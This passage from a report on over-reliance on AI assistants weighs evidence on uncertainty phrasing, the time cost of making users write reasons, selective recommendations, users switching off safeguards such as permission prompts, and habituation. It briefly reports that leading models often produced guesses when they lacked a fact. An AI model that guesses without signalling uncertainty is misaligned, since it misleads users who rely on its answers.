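Such documents state what a company intends. To find out whether they reduce over-reliance, researchers would have to test both whether the assistant follows the guidance and whether users then make better decisions. Users could still accept the same wrong answers even if the assistant asked about every assumption.

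Some evidence bears on each part, but none of it tests these documents directly. In autumn 2026, leading models differed greatly in how often they produced a guess when they lacked a fact, so users cannot assume that an assistant will indicate uncertainty. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment in which people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers that came with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. In the meal experiment, showing the system's confidence in uncertain cases made no significant difference.

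### What friction costs

Writing reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so the extra time was about 3 minutes for each flawed suggestion avoided. If only 5% were flawed and the effect stayed the same, it would be about 30 minutes, which is hard to justify for minor flaws such as a badly chosen adjective.

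Checking more carefully takes extra time on every output, including the correct ones. In the word puzzles, people who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. It would make more sense to add checking steps where errors are likely or serious. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023) that took a similar approach, showing a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. People thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice. This approach depends on knowing when the AI is likely to fail, which is difficult when its errors are isolated.

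People can often turn off safeguards that annoy them. One person Ghosh and colleagues interviewed said that the "what if" questions interrupted their thinking, and another called the assumptions questions "more annoying than helpful". Most users of Claude Code had at some point turned off some or all of its permission requests. A safeguard that works well in an experiment, where nobody can remove it, may therefore do little in an office if workers turn it off.

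Even a compulsory step may stop working as people get used to it. Each of these trials lasted a single session, and some of the students were already repeating the same few words by the eighth suggestion. A longer trial could insert known errors into people's work every few weeks and record whether those who have to write reasons still catch more of them after six months than those who don't.
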